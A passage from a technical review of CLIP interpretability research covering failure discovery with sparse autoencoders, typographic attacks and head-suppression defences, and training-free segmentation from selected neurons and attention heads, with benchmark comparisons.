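Generated pictures can combine objects that rarely appear together, so they don't show how often CLIP makes such mistakes in practice. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in real photographs. They trained a sparse autoencoder rather than using neurons. It learned to rewrite the class token's final vector as a weighted sum of up to 64 features from a set of 30,000.

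To find out how much a feature matters for one image and one text, they estimate how much the cosine similarity y between the two would fall if the feature's activation a were zero:

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} \approx a_j\,c_j\left[\cos(u_j,t)-y\,\cos(u_j,e)\right]$$

Here u is the feature's vector after the final normalisation and projection, t is the text embedding, e is the image embedding, and c is a positive scaling factor. The second form assumes that the normalisation's bias is small.

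The logit lens measures the first cosine by projecting the feature directly into the joint space and comparing it with the text. The second term corrects for the length of the embedding. If a feature points exactly along the image embedding, the two terms cancel and R is zero, however well the feature matches the text. R should be zero here because removing such a feature only shortens the embedding, and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length.

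Dreyer and colleagues criticise direct projection because it ignores how active a feature is on a particular image and how it interacts with other features. Their criticism concerns the output of the final block, where direct projection misses no effects through attention because there are no later heads. For a neuron in layer 9, direct projection does miss those effects. The second-order effect includes them and also depends on the neuron's activation.

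However, Dreyer and colleagues' criticism of the logit lens does apply to the way the attack selects neurons. The alignment between r and v doesn't measure how strongly a neuron acts. The correction for length matters less here, because rescaling an embedding changes its similarity to both classes by the same factor and can't change which class scores higher.

The attributions were tested on ViT-L/14 by removing the highest-ranked features one after another and measuring how fast the similarity fell. Rankings that included activation did better than direct projection alone. Multiplying the projection score by the activation worked about as well as the full formula, but often did worse when the test started with no features and added them back. The choice of reference images also mattered. When the attributions were averaged over unrelated images, direct projection alone gave the best ranking.

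To find failures, they worked out how much each feature normally contributes to each ImageNet class, using about 200 photographs per class. They then looked at photographs from other classes that still matched the class name well, and flagged any feature that contributed more than three standard deviations above its usual amount. After checking the flagged features by hand, they reported over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

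- 76 involve words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involve compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat".
- 21 involve text in the image.
- 57 involve spurious correlations, where something that often accompanies a class raises its score.

The benchmark also includes 50 spurious correlations that other researchers had already found in ImageNet, and it isn't clear whether the 57 include them. If they do, the new search found far fewer of this kind. These numbers are counts of problems, not error rates, so they can't be compared with the success rates of the generated pictures.

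About two-thirds of the cases come from ambiguous class names, which suggests that better names should help. The table shows how much they helped, measured by the change in AUC, which here is the probability that a real photograph of the class matches the text better than a misleading image does.

| Kind of failure | Sentence template | Longer class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
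| Compound nouns | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

Longer class names helped most with ambiguous words and didn't help with spurious correlations. The generated images most resemble the cases of spurious correlation, because they also rely on objects that CLIP associates with the wrong class. Rewording the class names therefore probably wouldn't protect CLIP from them.

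Dreyer and colleagues also tested a defence on a classifier that detects melanoma from the embeddings of a medical CLIP model. Two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier on embeddings randomly shifted along the "red" direction, which reduced the drop for melanomas from 20.6 points to 5.1. This required no new images and no changes to CLIP. A similar approach might work for the generated pictures if a few directions account for most of the mistakes.

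### Written words

A simpler way to mislead CLIP is to add written words to the image, which OpenAI named a typographic attack. *SCAM* (2025) collected 1,162 real photographs of objects with misleading words on them, and found that words added digitally had much the same effect as handwritten ones. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 26% on average across the 99 models *SCAM* tested. Typographic attacks also affect large models that combine a vision encoder with a language model, but the effect is weaker when the language model is larger.

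Researchers have traced these errors to particular attention heads by changing the heads and checking whether the errors disappear. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trained linear classifiers to identify the added word from the class token at each layer of several OpenCLIP models. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the second half of the network, just after a few heads that attend strongly to text. Stopping such heads from writing to the class token raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added words by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by less than one point.

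In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) described a way to find these heads without labelled images. They trained a sparse autoencoder variant with a separate encoder for each head and looked at the images that most activated each feature. In heads that read text, these images often had nothing in common except lettering. Such a feature would score as badly mixed on measures based on image similarity, such as the inertia that Bu and Gandelsman used, even though "written text" is arguably a single concept.

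Liu and colleagues then made the class token in those heads attend only to itself, so the heads could no longer carry any information from the patches. Averaged over five models, accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes rose from 45.6% to 82.4%. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H/14, on a set of only 171 images. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 1.0 point on average, and by 3.3 points in the largest model.

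They also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the selected set. On ImageNet photographs with added words, the average change from suppressing random heads ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models. Suppressing the selected heads produced gains of 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest model. This is much stronger causal evidence than there is for the neurons behind the generated pictures.

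The heads seem to detect lettering rather than meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled characters, their text score ranked the heads in ViT-B/16 almost identically (correlation 0.98). Suppressing these heads should therefore also make CLIP worse at reading signs and labels when a user wants it to, but the researchers haven't measured this effect. They warn that attackers might get around the defence with heavily warped or very faint text.

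## Segmentation masks from selected neurons

Segmentation assigns the pixels of an image to objects, and the pixels assigned to one object form its mask. Segmentation networks usually learn from hand-drawn masks. CLIP learned only from captions, but each of its neurons has a separate activation on every patch, so the activations of neurons that push the image embedding toward "dog" might also show where the dog is. Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to segment images with CLIP's vision transformer, and Bu and Gandelsman built another method from the neuron-head pairs of CLIP-ResNet.

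### The task and its scores

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 classes, each with a reference mask. The method receives the name of the object's class and only has to separate that object from its background. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, used the same photographs to compare heatmaps that explain a classifier's decisions. They reported three scores:

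- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the mask assigns correctly to object or background.
- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average of the IoU for the object and the IoU for the background.
- Mean average precision (mAP) uses the heatmap before anyone cuts it into a mask. It is high when the object's pixels have higher values than the background's, wherever the cutoff might fall.

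If an object fills 20% of a photograph and a method marks every pixel as background, its pixel accuracy is 80%, although it misses the whole object. The IoU is 80% for the background and 0% for the object, so their mean, the mIoU, is 40%.

### From a class name to a mask

The method starts with the 9,216 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32. It takes the dot product of each neuron's main direction, which summarises its second-order effects, with the embedding of the class name. It keeps the 200 neurons with the largest absolute values and averages their activations on each patch i:

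$$m_i(I)=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{n\ \text{selected}}p_i^{\,n}(I)$$

The method then rescales the averages to a range of 0 to 1 and marks everything above 0.5 as part of the object. ViT-B/32 has only 49 patches, so the original map is a 7×7 grid.

The second-order effects only choose the neurons. The mask itself comes from raw activations, so it shows where the chosen neurons are active, which may differ from where their influence on the image embedding comes from. A map of that influence would split the second-order effect by patch:

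$$s_i(I)=\sum_{n\ \text{selected}}\;\sum_{k,h}p_i^{\,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{k,h}(I)\,\left\langle P\,W_{OV}^{k,h}\,w^{n},\,t\right\rangle$$

where t is the embedding of the class name and the inner sum covers all heads in layers after the neuron's own. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report results for such a map, though it needs only quantities that they already compute.

Taking the absolute value keeps a main direction's arbitrary sign from affecting the selection, but it also admits neurons that push the embedding away from the class. If such a neuron is active on grass, it will raise the values of the grass in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. Fixing the signs first and keeping only neurons with a positive dot product would avoid this.

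### Results on single objects

The table compares the selected neurons with the direct-effect method of 2023 and with several older kinds of heatmap, in percent.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| Direct effects | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| GradCAM | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
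| LRP | 62.9 | 35.8 | 68.5 |
| Rollout | 61.8 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Partial LRP | 55.0 | 35.5 | 66.9 |

Raw attention shows where the class token attends in a late layer, and rollout multiplies the attention maps of all layers. The two LRP methods trace a prediction backwards through the network, and GradCAM uses gradients. Chefer and colleagues combine backward tracing with gradients.

According to Gandelsman and colleagues, the neurons' heatmaps cover more of an object than the direct-effect heatmaps, which highlight a few distinctive parts. Attention weights, which scale the direct effects, could explain this. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a patch of a dog's face and 3 on a patch of its flank, and a later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.2 and 0.02. The head carries ten times as much of the neuron's output from the face as from the flank, but the activation map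 has the same value at both.

The evidence that the neurons' masks cover more of the object is a set of example heatmaps. If the masks covered much more of it without spilling onto the background, mIoU should have risen by more than 0.9 points. To settle this, the paper could report the share of each object that the masks cover and the share of each mask that lies on the object.

With 4,276 photographs, chance alone probably doesn't explain the neurons' small lead, but the choice of settings might. Gandelsman and colleagues don't explain why they chose 200 neurons or a cutoff of 0.5, whereas Chefer and colleagues use each map's average as the cutoff. The cutoff can't affect mAP, where the neurons lead by 0.8 points.

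The published scores also vary a lot between set-ups. In their 2023 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues reported an mIoU of 54.5 for the direct-effect method, 3.6 points below the figure in the later table, perhaps because they used a different CLIP model. Chefer and colleagues' method reached 61.95 on a vision transformer trained as a classifier and 49.1 on CLIP. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) reproduced the published scores for raw attention almost exactly but not those for LRP and rollout, and traced the differences to small implementation details.

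The selected neurons therefore do about as well as direct effects, and both clearly outperform the older heatmaps on CLIP. A better network or a different cutoff could easily matter more than the choice between these two methods.

### Many classes at once

PASCAL Context is a harder test because a photograph can contain many of its 59 classes, and the method has to choose a class for every pixel. Bu and Gandelsman tried this with the CLIP-ResNet model RN50x16. For each class, they selected the k neuron-head pairs whose directions were most similar to the class name. They then combined two kinds of map:

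$$\hat L_i(I)=\sum_{r=1}^{k} Z_i^{\,n_r}(I)\;L_i^{\,h_r}(I)$$

Z is the activation map of the pair's neuron. L is the map of the pair's head and measures how much the head's output from each position adds to the class's score. Each position is assigned to the class with the highest total.

In the paper's example, the neuron maps for "dog" highlight a cat in the same photograph. Multiplying them by the head maps helps because an activation then contributes little where the head map is near zero and counts against the class where the head map is negative. All results in the table use the same network and image processing.

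| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | 16.5 |
| Self-self attention | 22.2 |
| MaskCLIP | 22.8 |
| Head maps only | 24.7 |
| Neuron maps multiplied by head maps | 26.2 |

MaskCLIP removes the mixing between patches in the last attention layer and compares each patch's own output with the class names. Self-self attention makes patches attend to others with similar queries or similar keys. The head maps alone beat both methods, and multiplying them by the neuron maps adds only 1.5 points.

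Neuron maps alone do far worse than head maps here, whereas on ImageNet-Segmentation the neurons did slightly better than direct effects. The two comparisons use different networks and different tasks. A neuron's activation on a patch is the same whichever class name the user supplies, so a "dog" map and a "cat" map differ only in which neurons are selected. That may be enough to find the one object in a photograph but not to tell neighbouring objects apart.

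The product of the head map and the neuron's activation is also not a part of the image embedding. A neuron-head pair's contribution from one position contains the neuron's activation once. The head map already includes the output of every neuron, so multiplying it by the activation counts the selected neuron twice and includes all the others. The formula is a useful rule of thumb for making masks, but it doesn't isolate the selected pair's contribution.

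The method worked best with 20,000 pairs, about 14% of the total. With only 100, it did worse than the head maps alone. Bu and Gandelsman expected fewer pairs to work better, because similarity to the class name falls steeply down the ranking and the maps become noisier, and they don't explain why this didn't happen.

If we group the pairs by head, the formula multiplies each head map by the summed activations of all the neurons selected with that head. With 20,000 pairs, each head has an average of 417 neurons, many of them barely related to the class. Their sum may work mainly as a general map of where the image contains something distinctive. A researcher could test this by choosing the neurons at random while keeping the number of pairs per head the same. If the score stayed near 26, the match between neurons and class names would matter little.

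### Other training-free methods

Bu and Gandelsman also quote a score of 40.1 for SC-CLIP, a method for vision transformers that needs no extra training. The score comes from *Self-Calibrated CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which used ViT-B/16, smaller image windows and sentence templates instead of bare class names. That score is without a background class, and adding one lowers it to 36.8. Bu and Gandelsman don't specify which version of the dataset they used.

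The scores of 26.2 and 40.1 are therefore not directly comparable, but each paper also ran MaskCLIP under its own conditions. Multiplying neuron and head maps beat MaskCLIP by 3.4 points on CLIP-ResNet, and SC-CLIP beat it by 13.9 points on ViT-B/16.

SC-CLIP repairs the patch tokens. Bai and colleagues measured how well the similarity of two patches predicts whether they show the same category. The AUC was 0.76 in CLIP's middle layers but only 0.66 in its last layer. Before the last layer, SC-CLIP finds about ten outlier tokens that draw too much attention and replaces them with averages of their neighbours. It also uses similarities from the middle layers to group patches, and runs the last layer a second time on features from earlier layers.

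Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, found a similar decline in the last layers of ViT-B/16, where the match between patches and text improved only slightly. Their method, LHT-CLIP, reduces the influence of those layers and groups patches using ten of the model's 144 heads.

Two other approaches change how patches attend to one another. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes patches with similar predicted classes attend to each other more. The best version of this method builds on ProxyCLIP, which takes patch similarities from a second vision model. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual attention formula with one that sets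 small weights to exactly zero.

The table shows what each change added on the 59-class version of PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16. The protocols differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Starting point | Change | mIoU before | mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLIP with a simplified last layer | SC-CLIP | 35.4 | 40.1 |
| ClearCLIP | LHT-CLIP | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| ProxyCLIP | Feedback from predictions | 39.1 | 39.9 |
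| Query-query attention, whole image in one pass | Sparse attention weights | 21.8 | 27.8 |

None of these methods selects neurons, but their gains suggest that smoothing neuron maps with patch similarities from CLIP's middle layers might improve those maps too.

### What the masks reveal about the neurons

A good mask is evidence that neurons whose main directions align with a class name tend to be active on that kind of object. It connects what the neurons write with what activates them in particular parts of an image, which the lists of images with the largest effects can't show.

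The masks don't test the neurons' text descriptions, because the method compares each neuron's main direction with the class name and never uses the sparse text decomposition. A neuron could have a meaningless list of words and still be a good choice for the mask.

Averaging also hides selected neurons that don't match the object. Suppose 40 of the 200 selected neurons are active only on the object, and the activations of the other 160 average to the same value on every patch. The 160 then add a constant to the map, and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes it, so the mask is identical to the one the 40 would have produced alone. A neuron that responds to both cars and boats can also go unnoticed, because it doesn't degrade a car mask unless the photograph also contains a boat.

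It's unclear how much the class name contributes on ImageNet-Segmentation, because a map that only highlights the most prominent object can evidently do well. Raw attention and rollout produce the same map for every class, yet raw attention scores highest among the older methods in the CLIP table. In Chefer and colleagues' tests on the classifier, rollout reached an mAP of 84.8, close to the 86.0 of their class-specific method.

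Some of the selected neurons may be of this kind. CLIP's text embeddings have a lot in common, so "dog" and "teapot" could select many of the same neurons. The 2023 method dealt with a related problem by subtracting the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes, but Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe a similar step for the neurons. They could repeat the test with the wrong class name for each photograph, and again with 200 random neurons from the same layers. If the scores hardly fell, the masks would be evidence that CLIP's late neurons respond to prominent objects, but not that the main directions identify which objects.
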